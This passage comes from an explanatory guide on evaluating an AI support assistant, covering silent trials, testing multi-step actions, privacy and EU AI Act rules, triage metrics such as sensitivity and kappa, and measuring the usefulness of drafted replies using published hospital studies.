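
### Assistants that take several steps

The problem is worse when an assistant acts. Suppose the company later considers letting it handle refunds, which are outside the present job. The assistant would look up the order, check the policy, issue the refund and tell the customer. In a silent trial it can do the first two steps, because they only require reading. It cannot really do the third, so the fourth has nothing to report. There are three common ways to continue:

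| Remedy | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The payment system checks the command and reports what it would have done, but moves no money | The real result, and later steps that depend on it |
| Simulated tools | The assistant works on a copy of the order and payment systems with test customers | Faults and reactions that the builders did not foresee |
| Approval of each step | A person approves every real action before it happens | Staff time, an independent answer, and the consequences of uncorrected mistakes |

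A dry run is good for finding forbidden or impossible commands, such as a refund larger than the original payment. But it doesn't carry out the commands, so an assistant that has issued a refund may check the order again, find no refund, and issue a second one. Managers cannot tell from the log whether the assistant would also issue two refunds in real use or is responding sensibly to a payment that seems to have failed.

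With simulated tools, the order does change, and the builders can make a card expire or a payment fail as often as they like. The quality of the test depends on the simulation. Even the simulated user in Wajo's tests sometimes made the wrong decision, and a company's copy of its payment system may lack the slow responses and half-finished records of the real one.

When a person approves each step, the assistant is again dealing with real customers and real payments. If a check takes a minute, a four-step refund takes four minutes of staff time, while a reply takes one. The reviewer also sees the assistant's proposal before making up her own mind. If she corrects the policy check at the second step, nobody finds out whether the assistant would have noticed the mistake at the third.

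Staff can fill part of the gap with records of past refunds. They can show the assistant each case up to a certain step, ask what it would do next, and compare its answer with what a colleague did. This tests single decisions in real situations, but not how the assistant handles the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. Joshi and colleagues recommend a more ambitious method, off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under different ones. They warn that its assumptions may not hold. For instance, if staff have always asked for proof of purchase, their records don't show what happens when the assistant doesn't ask for it.

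The remedies cover some of each other's gaps when used in sequence. The company could first use dry runs to remove invalid commands, then simulate failed payments and duplicate requests, and finally approve each step of real refunds, starting with small amounts it can afford to lose.

### Privacy and consent

A silent trial still involves customers because the assistant reads their messages. If it runs on the vendor's servers, those messages leave the company. Kwong and colleagues avoided this by running their model on a local computer. They also surveyed families, and 68 per cent of the 44 respondents supported using AI in their care. The Manchester researchers anonymised the data before analysing it, and their project counted as a service evaluation that did not need formal ethical approval.

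Removing names before the assistant reads the messages would change what the support team is testing, but the team can remove them from the log once the labels are complete. It should also limit who can read the log, set a date for deleting it, and check whether the vendor may use the messages to train its models.

The assistant may also detect a problem that the staff have missed. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this difficulty for hospitals, where a silent model may produce a warning that doctors could have acted on. This also complicates informed consent. Similarly, a customer with an outage would be unhappy if the trial recorded her problem correctly but did nothing about it. The simplest solution is for the labellers to read each day's mail on the same day. When a labeller finds an urgent message that nobody has answered, she records her label and then alerts the staff. The trial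 remains silent because she has not seen the assistant's output and acts only on her own reading.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for developers who want to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions before selling it or putting it into service. It applies to tests outside a regulatory sandbox, a testing environment that an authority supervises. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists education, employment, worker management, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the areas covered.

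AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains these conditions, says the developer must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, keep to a time limit and, with limited exceptions, register the test in an EU database. The developer must also sign a written agreement with the organisation where the test takes place, and competent people must oversee the work. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement cases, and this is separate from any consent that data-protection law requires. If they withdraw, the developer must delete their personal data. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

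The amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It extended Article 60, which covers real-world testing, to AI systems under the product laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. For products under the laws in Section B, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests and under what framework. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the extended provisions apply from, and Future of Life Institute's *Article 61* gives the same date for the rules on informed consent. The amendment also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and member states have until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

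The support inbox almost certainly falls outside Article 60, because sorting customers' questions is not on the list and the company is trying out a finished product, not developing one. Data-protection law still applies. Article 60 could apply if the company used the log to rate individual staff, since worker management is on the list. A developer testing an assistant that sorts job applications would probably still need consent, even if the assistant ran silently. The Act's definition of real-world testing, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a*, covers temporary testing for the system's intended purpose outside a laboratory, and it makes no exception for tests whose output nobody sees.

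## Measuring triage accuracy

After the first week of the silent trial, the managers can compare the assistant's log with the reference labels to see how good it is at triage, which here means sorting messages by urgency. Suppose it flagged 100 of the week's 1,000 messages. Each message then has one of four outcomes:

| | Urgent (50) | Not urgent (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (100) | 45 hits | 55 false alarms |
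| Not flagged (900) | 5 misses | 895 correctly left alone |

Researchers call the hits and false alarms true and false positives, and the other two outcomes false and true negatives. Three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the assistant flags, here 45 of 50, or 90 per cent. Engineers often call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unflagged, here 895 of 950, or 94 per cent.
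- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, here 45 of 100.

Precision depends heavily on how common urgent messages are. If only five in 1,000 were urgent, an assistant with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 62 messages, of which four or five would be urgent, for a precision of 7 per cent. A vendor's precision figure measured on another company's mail is therefore of little use to the managers.

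Readers need to consider sensitivity and specificity together. A system that flags a random tenth of all messages catches about 10 per cent of the urgent ones (its sensitivity) and leaves about 90 per cent of the others alone (its specificity). If it flags nine-tenths at random, its sensitivity rises to about 90 per cent and its specificity falls to about 10 per cent. The two figures add up to about 100 per cent for any random system, so only the amount above 100 reflects an ability to tell urgent messages from the rest.

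### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the assistant sorts correctly. In the example week, that is 940 of 1,000, or 94 per cent. A system that flagged nothing would score 95 per cent, because 950 messages were not urgent. Accuracy becomes more misleading as urgent cases get rarer. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), security analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. A system that dismissed every alert would therefore score close to 100 per cent.

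When urgent cases are common, a system that flags everyone as urgent can score well on accuracy. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,057 recorded conversations between nurses and patients in South Korean emergency departments, leaving out the most critical cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 73.8 per cent of patients correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.0 per cent. Flash caught 68 per cent of the urgent patients and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the others. Pro caught 91 per cent but wrongly flagged 77 per cent of the others. Since 72 per cent of the patients were urgent, labelling every patient urgent would have matched Pro's accuracy.

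Researchers often report the F1 score instead, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

This score ignores the cases a system correctly doesn't flag, so it doesn't reward flagging nothing. But in Lee and colleagues' data, calling everybody urgent would have scored 0.84, higher than the best of the seven models, which scored 0.82 when prompted without examples.

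A system tuned for accuracy may learn to miss threats. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) compared ways of improving a language model's instructions for sorting alerts from a company's security centre. On later alerts about stolen login credentials, instructions tuned mainly for accuracy were right 87 per cent of the time but caught only 49 per cent of the threats. The paper's own method, which rejects any instructions that miss a threat in a set of past alerts, caught every threat in the later alerts but was right only 54 per cent of the time because it raised so many false alarms. This less accurate version is probably better, because its false alarms stay in the analysts' queue, while a missed threat may leave an intruder in the network.

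### Getting labels that people can trust

All these measures depend on the accuracy of the labels. If one member of staff decides which messages were urgent, the managers are only measuring how well the assistant agrees with that person. It is better to have at least two people label each message, without seeing the assistant's answer or each other's. The managers then measure how well the labellers agree, and they settle disagreements by a rule they fixed beforehand.

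Raw agreement can be as flattering as raw accuracy. Suppose two labellers each mark 50 of the 1,000 messages urgent, and 40 of these are the same messages. They disagree about 20 messages and agree about 98 per cent. But two people who each picked 50 messages at random would agree about 90.5 per cent (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

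The labellers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually describe a value near 0.8 as substantial agreement, but the labellers agreed on only 40 of the 60 messages that at least one of them considered urgent.

A third labeller can settle the 20 disputed messages. If she rules that ten are urgent, the total is 50. Her rulings could decide whether the assistant passes, because that depends on whether it misses two or three urgent messages a week. If all five of the assistant's misses are among those ten, it caught every message that both original labellers considered urgent. The managers should still count the misses, since that was the rule, but they have learned that the assistant's errors are on borderline messages. The job statement may also need a clearer definition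 of "urgent" before the next trial.

With only two labellers, the managers could count a message as urgent if either labels it urgent. This is the cautious choice when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, although it would raise the number of urgent messages from 50 to 60. Labelling a week's mail takes each person about 17 hours at a minute a message. If the labellers agree well in the first two weeks, one person could label the rest while a second labels a random tenth as a check.

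Labels taken from people's ordinary work are much cheaper, but they may be consistently wrong in one direction. Lee and colleagues used the urgency levels that nurses had assigned on the day. To check these, two experienced physicians rated 50 randomly chosen patients without seeing the nurses' or the models' answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The physicians agreed with the nurses on 46 of the 50 patients and rated the other four as more urgent than the nurses had. If a model had correctly rated one of those four as urgent, the study could have counted its answer as a false alarm. Four cases are too few to show how often this happened.

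Chen and colleagues labeled alerts using analysts' daily decisions to escalate or dismiss them, and they acknowledge that these decisions reflect the company's own priorities and tolerance for risk. An assistant that has learned the analysts' habits, including their mistakes, gets a perfect score against such labels.

Hiding the assistant's answer may not be enough to keep labellers independent. In *Measure Before You Train* (2026), a study of sorting one person's multilingual inbox, the labelling spreadsheet deliberately left out the live system's prediction but showed two other proposed labels for each email, and a reviewer may be inclined to accept a suggested label. It also showed only 700 characters of each email's text, so the reviewer could have missed an urgent request near the end of a long message.

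### Scoring more than two grades

Many teams sort messages into several grades, such as "now", "today" and "this week". Counting only exact matches treats an outage marked "today" the same as one marked "this week". The managers would learn more from how many grades off the ratings are on average, and from separate rates for under-triage (rating a message less urgent than its label) and over-triage (rating it more urgent). Another common measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each error by the square of its size, so an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

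Paris, Agarwal and colleagues used all of these measures in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (2026). They wrote 100 hypothetical referrals for eyelid, tear-duct and eye-socket problems, and two surgeons put each into one of four urgency categories, from an appointment within two days to one within a year. ChatGPT 5.5 agreed most closely with the surgeons but chose the same category for only 41 per cent of the referrals. Its average error was 0.67 categories and its weighted kappa was 0.61, so most of its mistakes were off by one category.

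The direction of the errors is less clear. Paris and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro under-triaged 2 per cent of the referrals and over-triaged 74 per cent, but also that it recognised only 52 per cent of those in the two most urgent categories. Their figures imply that about 70 of the 100 referrals were urgent, so the model must have under-triaged more than 30 of them. Paris and colleagues may have swapped the two directions, which is easy to do when category 1 is the most urgent. A support team can avoid this mistake by naming its grades instead of numbering them.

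Some errors between grades have no practical effect. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on fault reports for Eclipse, a program for software developers. A version of Llama 3 missed 64 per cent of the "Critical" reports, mostly by marking them one level too low. Staff who read everything it marked "Major" or above would still see 95 per cent of the critical reports, but they would have to read 57 per cent of all reports in the test set, and about 74 per cent in the usual mix, where major reports are more common. For the support inbox, the most important division is between messages that someone reads the same day and messages that wait. The managers can group the grades on either side of that division and calculate sensitivity as before.

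### A test on 2,000 real patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, did for medical messages roughly what the managers want to do for support mail. They collected 2,000 texts that 1,679 patients in three US states had sent to their care teams between January 2023 and November 2025. The patients had Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers left out messages only about matters such as appointments or bills.

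Three physicians read each message without seeing the AI tools' answers or, at first, each other's. The majority decided whether the message described a hazard, such as a worsening drug problem or a child's overdose, and a senior physician settled any remaining splits. The physicians agreed well about hazards, with a kappa of 0.82. They found hazards in 165 messages, or 8.25 per cent of the total.

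The researchers set two targets in advance. A tool that worked without a physician needed a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 0.80 each, a standard they based on the trial of an approved AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease by itself. A tool whose flags a clinician would check needed only a sensitivity of at least 0.80.

They tested 13 configurations. Some were older methods, such as keyword rules and classifiers trained on similar messages. The others were three language models, each tested with and without labelled examples. The researchers had instructed all three models to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. The table gives the models' results without examples, with accuracy calculated from the published counts:

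| Tool | Hazards caught (of 165) | False alarms (of 1,835) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | – | 91.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 1.8% | 99.5% | 23.1% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 | 29.7% | 87.1% | 17.1% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 | 32.1% | 86.3% | 17.4% | 81.8% |
| Logistic regression, a simple trained classifier | 160 | 1,665 | 97.0% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 16.5% |

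Gemini had the highest accuracy of the tools, even though it missed 162 of the 165 hazards, and flagging no messages at all would have scored slightly higher. Sensitivity alone is also a poor basis for choosing a tool. The simple classifier caught 160 hazards, but it flagged 1,825 of the 2,000 messages, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 151. Claude and GPT-5.5 each caught roughly twice as many hazards as random flagging would have, which shows a real but modest ability to detect them.

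No configuration reached 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity. Basu and colleagues also tried 217 ways of combining the tools' results by vote and 156 pairings in which both tools had to flag a message. The best balance they found by voting was a sensitivity of 0.685 and a specificity of 0.575.

Two workflows met the lower target. In one, a more selective version of the simple classifier caught 85.5 per cent of the hazards and sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician. In the other, a clinician read the 878 of every 1,000 messages that at least two of the 13 tools had flagged, which caught 93.9 per cent of the hazards. A random 878 would have included about 88 per cent of the hazards, so running 13 tools gained about six percentage points. These workflows could help a clinic decide what to read first, but they would save it little reading.

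The same language models looked much better on scripted messages. The researchers also had 41 scenarios written by physicians, 27 of which described hazards:

| Model | Sensitivity, scripted | Sensitivity, real | With examples, scripted | With examples, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% | 100% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% | 74.1% | 2.4% |

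Giving each model eight similar labelled messages made Claude and GPT-5.5 perfect on the scripted hazards and worse on the real ones. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 27 scripted hazards. Basu and colleagues point to the patients' language. Colloquial expressions appeared in 59 per cent of the real messages and 20 per cent of the scripted ones. The physicians also wrote their scenarios to represent typical hazards, which may have made them easier to recognise regardless of wording. A company that tests its assistant on outage reports written by its own engineers could easily overestimate the assistant's accuracy in the same way.

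The results may understate what language models can do, because the researchers gave them a single set of safety instructions and no further training, while the classifiers had learned from messages sent by the same kind of patient. Each tool saw one message at a time and couldn't ask a question, although one reply might make a message like "my chest feels funny again" easy to judge. The study was retrospective, so it can't show whether any workflow would have protected patients. Several of the researchers work at Waymark, the company concerned. The patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid generally, so the figures shouldn't be applied to other patients, let alone to support mail.

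### How many urgent messages the managers need

The pass mark of about two missed urgent messages a week corresponds to a sensitivity of about 96 per cent. The assistant in the example week missed five, so it would have failed.

Only urgent messages help to measure sensitivity, so even a large trial may contain too few to measure it precisely. Two weeks of mail includes 2,000 messages, but only 100 are urgent. If the assistant catches 96 of those, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 90 to 98 per cent, or one to five misses a week. After twelve weeks, catching 576 of 600 would narrow the interval to about 94 to 97 per cent. That still includes sensitivities below the target, so the twelve-week limit is 16 misses, which requires a measured sensitivity of at least 97.3 per cent.

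Chen and colleagues' method caught every threat among the later alerts in three of four categories, but there were only 66, 19 and 5 threats to catch. Catching five out of five is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 57 per cent. In the fourth category, the method caught all 40 threats in the past alerts used to tune it, but only 81 per cent of those in later alerts.

### Checking the messages nobody flagged

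Checking only the messages that the assistant flagged takes much less work than labelling every message, but it measures precision and not sensitivity. In the example week, the managers would find that 45 of the 100 flagged messages were urgent, but they would not find the urgent messages that the assistant missed among the other 900. They might even prefer a worse assistant, because one that flagged only the 20 most obvious outages would have perfect precision but miss 30 urgent messages.

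The managers can solve this by also reading a random sample of the unflagged messages. Suppose they read 180 of the 900 and find one urgent message. Each message in the sample stands for five, so the assistant probably missed about five in all. Its estimated sensitivity is 45 / (45 + 5), or 90 per cent.

This estimate is very uncertain. Finding one urgent message in such a sample is consistent with one to about 25 misses, and so with a sensitivity of 64 to 98 per cent. If the assistant had missed five, there is about a one-in-three chance that the sample would contain none of them and the managers would conclude it had missed nothing. Repeating the check for twelve weeks narrows the range considerably. If they found 12 urgent messages among 2,160 sampled, and the assistant had flagged 540 correctly, its sensitivity would be between about 84 and 94 per cent, which would be enough to fail it.

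Managers can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily where they expect misses, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose 100 of the unflagged messages are complaints and 800 are routine questions, and managers read 90 of each. Each urgent message they find among the complaints represents about 1.1 misses, while each one they find among the routine questions represents about 8.9, so adding the unweighted counts would give the wrong total.

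### A live result from security alerts

The security company Sophos uses this kind of check day to day. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, based largely on how analysts have recently handled similar ones. The system is a trained classifier, not a language model. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts from Sophos's customers and closed 61 per cent before an analyst saw them.

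The system sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, spread evenly across alert categories, to find those it would have closed wrongly. The sample also gave the classifier new human decisions to learn from, so that it didn't simply learn to repeat its own. Turcotte and colleagues used the sample to estimate a false negative rate of 1.36 per cent, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

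"False negative rate" can mean either the share of important items that a system missed or the share of the items it dismissed that were important. In the example week at the support inbox, the assistant missed five of the 50 urgent messages, or 10 per cent, but those five were only 0.6 per cent of the 900 messages it left unflagged. Turcotte and colleagues use the term in the first sense when they compare their system with others, which would make the live sensitivity 98.6 per cent. But a sample of closed alerts most directly gives the rate in the second sense. If that is what they reported, the system wrongly closed about 26,000 alerts in six months, and its sensitivity could be a good deal lower. Anyone who gets a false negative rate from a vendor should ask what it is a percentage of.

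Most of these misses did little harm, because the same attack usually set off other alerts that the system passed on. The researchers traced the only two exceptions to alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly. The support inbox has some of the same protection, since a general outage will probably produce several messages and the assistant needs to flag only one. That protection may not extend to a customer who has lost her own data, because she may write only once.

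### Letting the assistant pass on unsure cases

The assistant doesn't have to decide about every message. The managers can let it answer "unsure" and give those messages to a person, which researchers call deferral. Suppose they had allowed this in the example week, with the following result:

| Assistant's answer | Messages | Of which urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 90 | 42 |
| Unsure | 60 | 6 |
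| Not urgent | 850 | 2 |

The assistant's sensitivity now depends on how the managers count the six urgent messages it was unsure about. Leaving them out gives 42 of 44, or 95 per cent. Counting them as misses gives 42 of 50, or 84 per cent. If staff read all 60 messages the assistant was unsure about and recognise the six urgent ones, the assistant and staff together catch 48 of 50, or 96 per cent, which is close to the pass mark. Reading those 60 messages takes an hour, compared with nearly 17 hours for the whole inbox.

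The same choice has a large effect on published results. Turcotte and colleagues also tested DeepCase, an earlier system that leaves an alert unscored if its confidence is too low or it has no record of anything similar. On alerts from simulated attacks, its sensitivity was 93 per cent with the unscored alerts excluded and 67 per cent with them included. It left about 7 per cent of the alerts unscored, but three-quarters of those were malicious. It would be sensible for a company using DeepCase to send the unscored alerts to an analyst, because letting them expire would mean missing a third of the alerts from attacks.

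Deferral helps only if the assistant is unsure about the messages it would otherwise misjudge. The managers can ask it to state its confidence, run it twice on each message, or compare it with a second model. Whichever method they choose, they should count the urgent messages among those it was sure could wait. In the table above, there are two in 850, or 0.2 per cent. When Basu and colleagues used disagreement between their tools to measure uncertainty, 244 messages had at most one flag. Ten of those, or 4.1 per cent, described hazards, which is half the average rate but still much too high for a clinic to leave the messages unread.

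Agreement between models can also be more reliable for one answer than for another. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that two models were relatively reliable when they agreed that a patient could manage at home, but not when they agreed that a clinician should review the case urgently. The researchers suggest testing automatic acceptance only for the low-risk answer, with audits, and leaving urgent and emergency cases to people even if the models agree.

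The managers also need to limit how often the assistant may answer "unsure", because one that deferred on all 1,000 messages would never miss anything. They should set this limit and the pass mark before the trial, and apply the pass mark to the misses that remain after staff have read the unsure messages. The people who set the reference labels can't also read the unsure messages, or the trial won't measure those misses fairly.

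## Measuring whether drafts are useful

A message in the support inbox has no single right reply, although it does have one right urgency mark once the labellers have settled their disagreements. Two experienced members of staff might answer the same complaint differently, and the customer might be happy with either answer. During the silent trial, people can still judge whether a draft gives false information or misses the question, which is all the 6.25 per cent pass mark requires. But they can't tell whether the drafts help the staff, who don't see them until drafting moves to approve-each.

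From then on, the managers can measure usefulness in several ways:

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | How often staff start from the draft | How much of it they keep |
| Amount of editing | How far the sent reply differs from the draft | Whether the changes mattered, and the time spent checking the rest |
| Total time | Minutes from opening a message to sending the reply | Effort, and the quality of the reply |
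| Blind quality rating | What people think of a draft without knowing who or what wrote it | Whether busy staff would use it |
| Errors sent | Mistakes that remain in replies after staff have approved them | The time it took to remove the others |
| Outcome for the recipient | Whether the reply solved the customer's problem | Which part of the reply helped |

Much of the evidence on drafts in live use comes from hospitals, where patients write to their care teams through an online portal. By the summer of 2023, Epic, which makes medical records software, was adding drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4 to clinicians' inboxes at a few American health systems. A clinician who opens a patient's message also sees a draft reply, and can start from that or from a blank one.

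### How many drafts people use

The use rate is the share of drafts that people take as the starting point of what they send. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 162 Stanford clinicians tried the drafts for five weeks in 2023 and used 20 per cent of them on average. That average gives every clinician the same weight, however few messages they answered. Pharmacists in primary care used 44 per cent, but each had a draft for only about 17 replies. Physicians and other senior practitioners in primary care had a draft for about 78 replies each and used 15 per cent. Across all replies with a draft, the use rate was about 14 per cent.

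Other published rates divide by different totals, so ranking them would be a mistake. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff in nine Colorado clinics used 12 per cent of all 21,323 drafts the AI wrote. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) gives 19.4 per cent for 75 professionals at a New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. There, the AI also wrote drafts for the 80 per cent of messages that got no reply. The 19.4 per cent presumably leaves those drafts out, since otherwise staff would have used a draft for nearly every reply they sent. If so, they used only about four in every 100 drafts the AI wrote.

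The highest rate comes from a Dutch university hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024 and started 58 per cent of them from the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, also compared the drafts with the replies sent. In 302 of the 529 replies that started from a draft, the match was below 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that some clinicians may have clicked the wrong button. The other 227 replies, 25 per cent of the total, had a match of at least 10 per cent.

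A support team should therefore decide in advance what counts as using a draft. It should also look at the rate of use for each kind of message. In the Dutch hospital, the rate ranged from 21 per cent in oncology to 100 per cent in orthopaedics, even though every department's drafts came from the same instructions.

### How much of a draft survives

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share. One version divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the sent reply. Suppose the assistant drafts "We will refund you within five days" and the member of staff changes it in one of two ways:

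| Reply sent | Edit distance in words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| We will not refund you within five days | 1 | 7 of 8, or 88% |
| Within five days we will refund you | 6 | 7 of 7, or 100% |

The first change reverses the meaning but hardly affects either score, while the second preserves the meaning and has six times the edit distance. The managers can use either measure to see that staff are rewriting nearly everything, but not to find out whether a draft was wrong.

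Scores of this kind also need a baseline. In the Dutch hospital, replies that clinicians started from a blank page had a median ROUGE-1 of 16 per cent, since any two replies to the same patient share some words. Where clinicians kept more than a trace of the draft, the median was 86 per cent. The 302 replies that fell below the 10 per cent cut-off on a related score, BLEU-1, had a median ROUGE-1 of 58 per cent. Anyone who saw only that figure would think the clinicians had kept more than half of the text.

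Before any staff see the drafts, the managers can compare them with replies that staff wrote without help. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) did this for messages to primary care clinics. A language model matched each sentence of a clinician's reply with the draft and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. The two best systems would have reduced the editing by 25 to 26 per cent, while using another clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced it by 24 per cent. The clinicians disagreed so much about what to write that a good draft could score badly.

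Their comparison of content is more useful for improving drafts. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 2 per cent of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 per cent of drafts, and the clinicians in 34 per cent of replies. A support assistant with the same habit would answer "it's broken again" with a page of advice when it should ask what the customer sees on the screen.

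A draft that needs few edits doesn't always save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed an estimated 8 per cent of the text in 24 drafted reports but reported no significant time saving. They were responsible for the reports, so they had to verify the other 92 per cent as well. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text by hand, but it introduced errors.

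### When drafts save time

A draft takes time to read even if the reader then discards it. The balance for the support inbox depends on four quantities:

- *w* is the time it takes to write a reply unaided, here 4 minutes.
- *r* is the time it takes to read a draft and decide whether to use it, here half a minute.
- *e* is the time it takes to edit a draft that staff use, here 2 minutes. This includes the one-minute check for errors that the managers assumed when they set the pass marks.
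- *u* is the use rate.

With drafts, the average reply takes *r* + *ue* + (1 − *u*)*w*. Subtracting this from *w* gives the time saved per message:

*u*(*w* − *e*) − *r*

Drafts therefore pay only if

*u* > *r* / (*w* − *e*) = 0.5 / (4 − 2) = 25%

| Use rate | Saved on drafts that staff use | Spent reading all 1,000 drafts | Weekly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 240 minutes | 500 minutes | 260 minutes lost |
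| 20% | 400 minutes | 500 minutes | 100 minutes lost |
| 25% | 500 minutes | 500 minutes | No change |
| 58% | 1,160 minutes | 500 minutes | 660 minutes saved |

The result is sensitive to editing time. If a typical edit took three minutes instead of two, staff would have to use half the drafts to break even. At three and a half minutes, they would have to use all of them.

Often the easiest improvement is to show fewer drafts. Suppose staff use half of the drafts for 400 routine questions and 5 per cent of those for the other 600 messages. They use 23 per cent of drafts overall, and the team loses 40 minutes a week. If the software showed drafts only for the routine questions, staff would save 400 minutes on the 200 drafts they used and spend 200 minutes reading all 400. The team would gain 200 minutes a week without any improvement in the assistant's writing.

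There is also a limit to how much time better drafts can save at approve-each. Even a draft that needed no changes would take half a minute to read and a minute to check, so staff could save at most two and a half of the four minutes. Saving the rest would require moving to spot-checked.

### What hospitals measured

Three of the hospital deployments used computer logs to time reading and writing separately:

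| Deployment | Comparison | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | The same clinicians in an earlier five weeks | 6.7 seconds longer (not significant) | 5.1 seconds longer (not significant) |
| UC San Diego | Physicians without drafts at the time | 21.8% longer | 5.9% shorter (not significant) |
| Dutch hospital | Replies that clinicians started from a blank page | 19 seconds longer | 14 seconds shorter |

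None of these supports the savings in the last row of the table for the invented inbox. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians took a median of 153 seconds for the whole reply when they kept more than a trace of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison makes the drafts look more useful than they were because it leaves out the replies where clinicians started from a draft and then deleted most of it, which took a median of 171 seconds. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, and probably did so for messages that suited it.

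The New York study did find that turnaround was 6.76 per cent shorter with drafts, or about 20 seconds a message, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The study covered more than 55,000 messages over ten months (NYU Stern, *Research Highlights*), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers didn't assign drafts at random, so staff may have used them on messages that were quicker to answer anyway. Staff also had to read or ignore drafts on messages they didn't answer, which could cancel some of the gain.

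### Why random assignment matters

A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the drafts from changes that would have happened without them. Suppose half the messages in the support inbox are routine questions that take three minutes to answer and half are harder ones that take five, for an average of four minutes. If the drafts are introduced in a week when three-quarters of the messages are routine, the average falls to three and a half minutes even if nobody uses the drafts.

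Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 physicians who had not volunteered. In the first three weeks, the median time to write a reply fell from 70 to 60 seconds among those with drafts. A before-and-after study would have shown a saving of 14 per cent, but the median also fell from 71 to 64 seconds among the volunteers still waiting for drafts.

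The estimated saving in writing time, taking all three groups into account, was 5.9 per cent, but the results were consistent with anything from a 17 per cent saving to a 6 per cent increase. The increase in reading time was clearer. At their usual pace, the volunteers spent about six seconds more reading and perhaps four seconds less writing. Their replies also became 17.9 per cent longer.

Stanford's study had no comparison group, so its finding of no change is less certain than San Diego's. If messages became harder during the study, that could have hidden a real time saving. But both studies found roughly the same thing, so it seems unlikely that either missed a large saving.

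A support team can run a better experiment than either hospital did, because its software can hide the draft on a random half of the messages. The same people then answer both halves in the same weeks. To avoid repeating the weakness of the Dutch comparison, managers should compare all messages that had a draft against all those that did not, whether or not staff used the draft.

The number of messages they need depends on how much reply times vary. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *δ* minutes at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each half needs about

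15.7 × *s*² / *δ*²

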